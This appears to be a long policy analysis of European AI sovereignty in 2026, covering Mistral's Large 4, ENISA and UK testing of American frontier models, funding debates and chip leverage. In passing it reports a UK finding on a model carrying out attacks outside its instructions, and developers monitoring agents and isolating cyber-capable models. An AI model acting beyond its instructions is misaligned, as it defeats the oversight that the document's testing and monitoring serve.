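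ENISA also has access to stronger closed models. *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (Bénin Web TV, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown vulnerabilities and develop new ways to exploit them on well-protected systems when it has suitable tools and access. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) describes the tests as part of the EU's effort to improve its own security. Officials can learn more about the coming danger from these models than from Large 4, because cheaper or open models may later be able to do the same things.

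The EU already needs this knowledge. The Commission's internal IT department wants automatic defences for certain high-risk attacks, according to a document that Politico obtained. The department worries about attacks that begin outside working hours, spread quickly between systems or remove large amounts of data before staff can respond. Those defences must be fast enough to keep up with attacks that use the best available model, whoever built it.

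Mistral is more useful on safeguards for open weights, a problem that the leading American companies mostly avoid by keeping their best models closed. OpenAI says it strengthened isolation for Astra, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored its agents. These measures protect a model on the company's own computers, but an open-weight developer can't control the copies that others download. Mistral could show officials which safeguards still work after someone has downloaded and altered Large 4. If most of them fail, European governments should know that before they negotiate rules for open models.

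Private partners may currently learn more from Mistral than public ones do. Orange Cyberdefense, a large French security company, has early access to a version of Large 4 specialised for security work, according to ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité*. It plans to use the model for authorised attacks on clients' systems and for investigating incidents, with access controls and human supervision. Its experts will tell Mistral what works and what does not. Some clients are public bodies, but under the agreement the detailed feedback goes to Mistral, not to a European regulator.

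Governments could also learn from incidents. Mistral says it changes its protections in response to live monitoring, so it must have some record of what people try to do with its hosted models. Officials could use that record to see which kinds of misuse are increasing in Europe and whether they resemble the cases American companies report. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models during tests, which European officials could read without having a developer of their own. A comparable report from Mistral would add a European case, though it could not cover copies that people run privately.

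### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute is the best comparison because it does the work that a national developer is supposed to make possible. It tested Claude Mythos Preview before launch, helped examine the safeguards of Fable 5, and tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra without its cyber filters. American companies built all three models. Britain's largest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has belonged to an American company since 2014.

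Britain obtained this access through voluntary agreements with the developers. The institute offered them skilled testers and an outside judgement. It also recruited experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government can therefore gain an insider's understanding by hiring people who have worked at AI companies, without owning or hosting the company that trains the model.

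Having a local AI industry may have made the British institute's work much easier. DeepMind helped make London home to hundreds of AI researchers, and the institute could recruit from among them. But France had a similar advantage even before Mistral, whose founders came from the Paris laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta. The British experience therefore supports keeping researchers in Europe more strongly than it supports having a European-owned developer.

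Britain's close security relationship with the United States probably helped as well. American companies may find it easier to share a dangerous model with a government that already receives American intelligence than with an EU agency serving 27 countries. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and Astra only after their launch, while the British institute tested such models beforehand. Even if European governments hired excellent testers, they might still have to wait longer than Britain for access.

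Mistral could help close this gap by giving European testers practice. ENISA or the AI Office could work with an unfinished Mistral model, learn which questions to ask its engineers, and use the same methods when an American company offers access. Chinese weights are good for practising automated tests, but testers who use them cannot ask the engineers to explain an odd result or change the model and try again. British testers have gained this experience by working with foreign developers, so Mistral would speed up European learning but is not essential to it.

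The British institute also publishes some of what it finds. Its result on Astra's attacks outside the model's instructions gave every government a number to discuss, including those that could not test the model. Another British test drew attention abroad in Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The public authorities have kept their findings on Large 4 private, so nobody outside can use them in the same way.

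Testing gives a government only limited power over what happens next. Britain had tested the models, but it got no exemption when the American government cut off foreign users in June. It could still explain the danger better than a government that had never tested them. ENISA's work has had some influence of this kind. In July, when the agency had not yet obtained Mythos 5, the EU's banking, insurance and markets supervisors cited its work in calling for stronger controls on frontier AI risks.

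### When the company chooses the evidence

Mistral decides which version officials receive, what it tells them about training and, in most cases, which results the public sees. It also wants to sell to the same governments. Officials may therefore hear a lot about American models refusing requests and the danger of losing access to them during a cyberattack, both of which favour Mistral, and much less about the requests that Large 4 should have refused.

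Selective reporting can remove nearly all the value from a reassuring test. Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 50% of the time. If the company runs one test and must report the result, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. If the company instead runs five independent tests of the same quality and reports only one that the model passed, the probability rises only from 50% to 51%, because a safe model will almost always pass at least one and a dangerous model will do so 97% of the time.

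The numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that Mistral hid failed tests of Large 4. But before officials rely on the 96.6%, they need to know how many tests Mistral ran, which ones it left out and whether it chose the tests in advance. The Peking University study found that officials in 2023 probably trusted Mistral more because it was European, but a selected result is no more informative when it comes from a European company.

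European governments have reasons to be gentle with Mistral. France holds a stake in the company through Bpifrance, and the French armed forces use its products. An EU-backed fund also invested in September. A French ministry that published a bad test result could hurt the state's investment, embarrass a military supplier and weaken a company the president has promoted. The British institute has fewer such conflicts when it tests an American model, although Britain also wants American AI companies to invest there.

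The AI Act can compel companies to disclose some information, but it too relies first on self-reporting, since developers must notify the Commission when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold. On its documentation page for Large 3, Mistral classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. This is consistent with Large 3 having stayed below the threshold. Large 4 probably reached it, so the AI Office has good reason to ask for the training records and check the company's classification itself.

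ENISA is well placed to run the comparison with Mythos that Mistral has not published, because it can use Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Mistral's open weights. It would need versions of the American models that do not refuse the work, and its own experts would have to verify each model's reported flaws. The results would show how accurate Mensch's claim in May was. ENISA could publish the scores without revealing any flaw that attackers could still exploit.

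## September to December 2026: whether Europe should pay for frontier models

Catching up with the leading American developers would cost Mistral far more than it has raised, so its future as a developer of large models depends partly on whether European governments help to pay. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could gain greatly from AI without developing frontier models itself. DCNews, citing Politico, reports that the EU's top leaders in general shared this view and wanted European companies to build applications on foreign models. Mensch replied in October that those who do not build models have no say over access, licences or releases.

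### The case for using foreign models

A factory that uses AI to keep its machines running gains about the same whoever trained the model. Von der Leyen's case rests on this, because Europe has many factories and a great deal of industrial data. She told French employers in August that European businesses were taking up AI at a similar pace to American ones and now needed to scale up, according to The National (2026). Her figures for 2025, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, show plenty of room for that, with 37% of EU businesses using AI compared with 66% in Finland. If the whole EU matched Finland, nearly 80% more businesses would be using AI without anyone training a new European model.

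Frontier models are also expensive and soon out of date. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates in *AI Preparedness* that the cost of training them has multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016, and that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If that trend continued for three more years, one run in 2030 would cost about 14 times as much (2.4³), or $14 billion. That is roughly four times what Mistral raised in September, and it excludes the cost of failed experiments and of the computers that serve customers. The trend may well slow, because few companies can afford such sums, but a government that starts paying for frontier models should expect the bill to rise every year.

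A year earlier, in September 2025, von der Leyen had told the European Parliament that "European AI is crucial for our independence," and heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reported that the Commission wanted to promote European base models. The American cut-off of June 2026 should have strengthened her earlier view. Her change of emphasis therefore probably had more to do with cost than with new confidence in foreign suppliers.

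### Mensch's answer

In his Le Monde column, Mensch argued against comparing AI models with the internet, where companies made money from applications without owning the network underneath. As ITPro quotes him, the internet ran on open protocols that nobody owned, whereas an AI model determines what an application can do. The owner of a closed model can raise the price, retire the version a customer depends on, or cut the customer off. He predicted that Europe would end up with second-tier export versions and pay trillions of euros in licences, but ITPro reports no calculation behind that sum. In Berlin in early November, he called it a "trap" to concentrate on industrial AI and leave the models to the United States and China.

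Mensch is right about closed models, but a ministry willing to run a downloaded Chinese model could protect itself against a sudden cut-off without Europe training its own. But he expects export controls from both the United States and China, and Chinese developers could stop publishing their models. A European developer is therefore largely insurance against losing access to new foreign models.

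Whether the insurance is worth buying depends on its price. Research commissioned by CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, estimates that making Europe's AI sovereign would cost €115 billion over ten years, or €11.5 billion a year, ITPro reports. Suppose a long cut-off cost the EU 1% of its annual output, or about €180 billion, and European models could prevent the whole loss. The insurance would pay for itself if the chance of such a cut-off were above 6.4% a year. If the models could prevent only half the loss, the chance would have to be nearly 13%. With the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion, spread over the same ten years, a 1% chance each year would be enough if the models prevented the whole loss. The size of the loss is invented, and neither estimate is for a frontier developer alone, but within this range a reasonable finance minister could decide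 either way.

### Access, licences and releases

Two of Mensch's three items, access and licences, concern supply. The third, releases, matters more for severe risk, but building models helps less there than he suggests. A government with a national developer may influence that developer's releases, but it gains no say over Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The AI Act already gives the Commission some say over those through the power to order a recall, but only from the EU market.

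Von der Leyen's approach also has a drawback, because adopting American models could raise European productivity while weakening the EU in negotiations with the American government. Between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American AI models, according to The National. As more factories and ministries come to depend on them, Europe becomes a more valuable customer, but losing access would also hurt it more. Officials could limit the damage by requiring critical services to be able to switch models, which would cost much less than training one.

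Neither of them was mainly arguing about risk. Mistral saw Altman's and Amodei's calls for a slower pace as a tactic to protect the American lead, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report. A government that paid Mistral to catch up but might later want the company to show restraint would have to make that a condition of the funding.

### Lescure, EUROPA and three laboratories

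When Mistral was still worth nearly €12 billion, Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, told reporters in San Francisco, "If European artificial intelligence comes down to Mistral, then we are lost." He wanted a whole ecosystem of companies, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. He declined to say whether he wanted Mistral to keep pursuing the most powerful models or to become a profitable services company, saying that companies do what they can and what they want. This matters for diplomacy because nearly everything Mistral might offer a negotiator depends on its continuing to train large models, and the French government was not prepared to insist on that.

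The Commission had already backed a second project in June, when it chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source model on the EU's public supercomputers. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, and Mistral is not a member. The model is to have more than 400 billion parameters and work in all 24 official EU languages. If it uses all its parameters for every token, training will pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4 trillion tokens (10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^11)), a modest amount by current standards. A sparse design like Large 4's would need many more tokens to reach the threshold.

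The model's size and languages do not show how capable it will be. EUROPA's main advantage for risk diplomacy is that it will run on public machines. In return for access to those machines, the Commission could ask for the training logs, records of abandoned runs and a period of testing before release. Mistral has little reason to hand over such records voluntarily. If the contract included these terms, the AI Office could study the internal records of a large training run, even if the finished model were mediocre.

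Germany went further in early November, when, according to DCNews, its government presented a plan to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to help create at least three leading European AI laboratories by then. Industrial AI was still one of the plan's main aims, so it combined von der Leyen's priority with Mensch's. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said that only a European strategy could work. He thinks Europe has the talent but lacks the capital and computing power.

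Funding three laboratories would protect governments if any one company failed or was sold, and would let officials check one developer's advice against another's, but the laboratories would have to share the money. If the leaders' training budgets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, a laboratory with a third of the money can afford only what it could have afforded with the full sum about 15 months earlier (ln 3 / ln 2.4 = 1.25 years). A developer that is already six months to a year behind could end up studying old dangers instead of current ones. Better training methods would reduce the delay but probably not remove it.

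Bálint Pataki warned against this kind of division in *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem*, an older article from the Centre for Future Generations. He compared the €13.5 million that the Dutch government put into a national language model with the $191 million it cost Google to train Gemini Ultra. He thought Europe should either pool its resources in one joint institution or concentrate on specialised models and on auditing other people's AI. Auditing would be especially useful in risk diplomacy, since other governments might want European inspectors even if they did not want European models.

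### What the leaders concluded in Dublin

The EU's 27 leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, from the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU, describes the format as intended for open discussion and strategic reflection, and nobody expected major decisions. The leaders agreed that Europe should use more AI and invest more in it while controlling the risks, and agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027.

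The leaders invited two outsiders, Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that Mensch joined the discussion of competitiveness and Hinton the discussion of AI's effects on society. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned of AI's dangers since. According to AFP, the leaders wanted his expertise on cybersecurity and on the dangers to jobs and human rights. Mensch told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, money and coordination.

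This division of labour is fairly good evidence about insider understanding. Although Europe's best-known model builder was in Dublin, the leaders turned to a retired Google researcher for advice on risk. They may have wanted a speaker with nothing to sell. But a company's knowledge of risk is less useful to diplomats if European leaders mainly ask its chief executive about investment.

António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, said the EU's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. He did not base Europe's influence on its developers either. Estonia and Finland, neither of which has a company like Mistral, made the most concrete proposal on severe risk. They asked for a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir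 le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Such a system could give Europe something to exchange with the American and Chinese governments, which had just set up an incident channel of their own.

Mensch had more success on funding. Von der Leyen told reporters in Dublin that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment, and Report.az's *Costa* (2026) says this included advanced AI models as well as chips and computing capacity. Two months earlier, she had said that Europe could prosper without frontier models. Her remarks before the meeting were still about industrial AI, so she had probably widened her programme without abandoning its original aim.

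### Finding the money

Europe had not secured most of the €500 billion, according to Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), which draws on Le Monde and Reuters. Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026) reports that Costa proposed an EU budget of €1,582 billion for 2028 to 2034, with 27.7% for competitiveness, security and defence together. That share is about €438 billion, which would be less than the €500 billion even if the EU spent all of it on technology.

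The leaders failed to agree on the budget on 26 November. Most opposed further cuts overall, but a large majority also wanted to protect farming and regional aid, which left little room for a big increase elsewhere. The budget needs unanimous approval, and Costa hoped for a deal by the end of the year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *24 країни ЄС підтримали пропозицію щодо додаткового кредиту Україні на EUR45 млрд*. The dispute also affects the seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for which the Commission hopes to raise about €30 billion in public and private money.

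On 2 December President Macron and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, received eight European technology companies at the Élysée. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists them as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML announced that they would develop European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. The Commission was preparing a sovereignty fund that could buy stakes in AI companies.

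Seven countries launched a non-profit laboratory the same day, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The French presidency values the laboratory's resources at more than €1 billion, but Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that only part of this is cash. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years in funding, computing time and engineering help.

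The governments are considering a further 100 million hours a year on public graphics processors. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, that would be 10^8 × 3,600 × 10^15, or 3.6 × 10^26 operations a year, about 21 times the main estimate for training Large 4. Older chips would provide much less. To train a very large model, the laboratory would also need many of the chips in the same place and could not divide the hours among dozens of projects.

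EFAI's founders want to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and simulation, so the laboratory may never produce a rival to Large 4. Its management will choose the first projects, which could include testing for dangerous capabilities. Officials would find it easier to ask for such testing from a public laboratory than from a company with customers waiting.

### Mistral's suppliers and customers

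A European developer gives Europe less independence if it relies on American companies. In July 2026 Mistral and Microsoft expanded their partnership, which Raconteur describes as multibillion-dollar. Microsoft will help finance new computing capacity in Europe, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and will offer Mistral's models in its products. In return, Microsoft can use some of Mistral's computing infrastructure.

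Nvidia is harder to replace than Microsoft. It sells chips to Mistral and develops open models with it. "It is very difficult to move forward without TSMC and Nvidia," Macron said on 3 December, according to Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026). TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's chips. Macron hoped to manage the dependence through long-term contracts and by persuading such companies to invest in France.

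This dependence is still milder than that of a company using Anthropic's models over the internet, because Mistral would keep the chips it already has. Mistral is therefore a fairly reliable supplier in a short crisis, but its models would fall further behind in a long dispute over chip exports.

Standart reports that Mistral has arranged for up to 200 megawatts of computing capacity at Campus AI in France, with 96 megawatts in the first phase. If each chip needs about 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the first phase could power about 38,000 chips. Mistral would need 32,000 to train a model with 10^27 operations in a year. If it used nearly all of the first phase for one such model, its consent to a limit on dangerous models could matter to other governments. But Mistral has promised some of the capacity to customers, and by the time the chips are running, the leading companies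 will be training with far more.

Customers are a second constraint. Raconteur lists Mistral's main customers as regulated industries, French companies, defence firms and public bodies, all of which have reasons to pay for a European supplier. Ecosia, the search engine that switched to Chinese models, had less reason to do so. Asked in Berlin whether companies should accept a higher price or a weaker model for the sake of sovereignty, Mensch said that no such compromise existed, but Ecosia plainly faced one.

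Because most of Mistral's customers are European, France also has less it could threaten to withhold from other governments. Mistral has begun looking for customers in Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, and winning them would help its diplomatic position more than another contract with a French bank.

Mensch expects political support to continue after the French presidential election in spring 2027. "We are not a personal project of Macron," he told an audience in California on 17 November, according to Boursorama's *Un projet personnel de Macron* (2026). He said he had met most of the candidates and that Macron's backing had been very useful. Mistral is preparing to list its shares, though not in 2026, and Europe would be the most natural place to do so. A listing would bring in money without tying the company to one government, but new shareholders might press it to drop expensive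 frontier training for services, the choice that Lescure declined to influence.

### What the next euro would buy

Europe already has two sources of influence that do not depend on Mistral. The first is its market, which gives foreign developers a reason to obey the AI Act. The second is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC needs those machines to make Nvidia's best products, and every leading American developer depends on a supply chain that includes ASML.

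| Use of the money | Effect on supply | Effect on talks about severe risk | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger European developer | Large, if its models are good enough | A better fallback, and possibly restraint to offer | Costs rise every year and Chinese open models may still be better |
| Enforcement of the AI Act | None | Information about foreign frontier models | Works on companies that want European customers, but not on governments |
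| ASML and chipmaking | Small at first, larger if Europe builds chip factories | A say over the hardware behind all frontier models | The Dutch government controls the exports, and a cut-off would hurt Europe too |
| Safety research and verification | Small | Tests and monitoring that other governments may want | Useful only if they agree to inspection |

The market is the cheapest of these to strengthen because the EU does not have to buy it. The AI Office lacks people who can tell when a developer's report leaves something out. Hiring a hundred of them at €500,000 each, a generous estimate of the pay needed to compete with AI companies, would cost €50 million a year. That is less than 2% of Mistral's September funding round, and the new staff could examine every developer that sells in Europe. The CFG report recommends hiring at close to industry pay and ranks this among the six most urgent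 of its 20 proposals.

Market access gave Europe less leverage in June, when Anthropic wanted to serve European customers but the US government stopped it. The Commission is looking for ways to put pressure on governments too. In October von der Leyen announced new mechanisms that would let the EU respond quickly to economic coercion of its members, if necessary by restricting access to the single market, according to Infostart's *Kényszerzubbonyt emlegetett Von der Leyen* (2026). She was speaking mainly about trade with China, but the EU could use the same kind of measure against an American cut-off. A stronger Mistral could make that threat more believable by giving European users a good replacement for the American models they would lose.

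ASML already has the whole market for its best machines, so more money would not increase its share. European governments have more trouble using that position than maintaining it. The Dutch government licenses exports, but the machines contain American parts, and the United States has already persuaded the Dutch to restrict sales to China. Stopping deliveries would also take effect slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, and it would eventually cut Mistral's supply of chips. CFG proposes mapping which countries depend on which parts of the European chip industry and coordinating decisions across the EU. That would cost far less than a chip factory, and governments would at least know what they could credibly threaten or offer.

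ASML's position may be more valuable for cooperation. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments that agreed to limit AI training could try to count chips as they left the factory and track where they went. CFG suggests that Europe develop hardware tracking and tamper-evident records and offer them as a broker between rivals. If the US–China dialogue ever produced a limit on training, each government would need to check that the other was keeping to it. A European monitoring system would then be more useful in the talks than another model a few months behind the leaders.

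But CFG's ranking is a matter of judgement. Its evaluators began with more than 40 ideas, several of them from CFG's own earlier work, and kept the 20 they expected to do well in five different futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. A joint European institution to train frontier models is on the list, but not among the six most urgent proposals. Two of those six, more computing capacity and a single capital market, would help Mistral considerably.

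Governments that finance Mistral could get more for their money by attaching conditions. Macron wants European companies to receive their first large contracts from European customers, and the Commission's planned fund may buy shares in those companies. The contracts or the share purchases could require a published safety framework, testing by the AI Office before release and prompt reports of failures during training. Meeting these conditions would cost Mistral a tiny fraction of what it spends on a training run. The funding announcements of November and December mention no such conditions.
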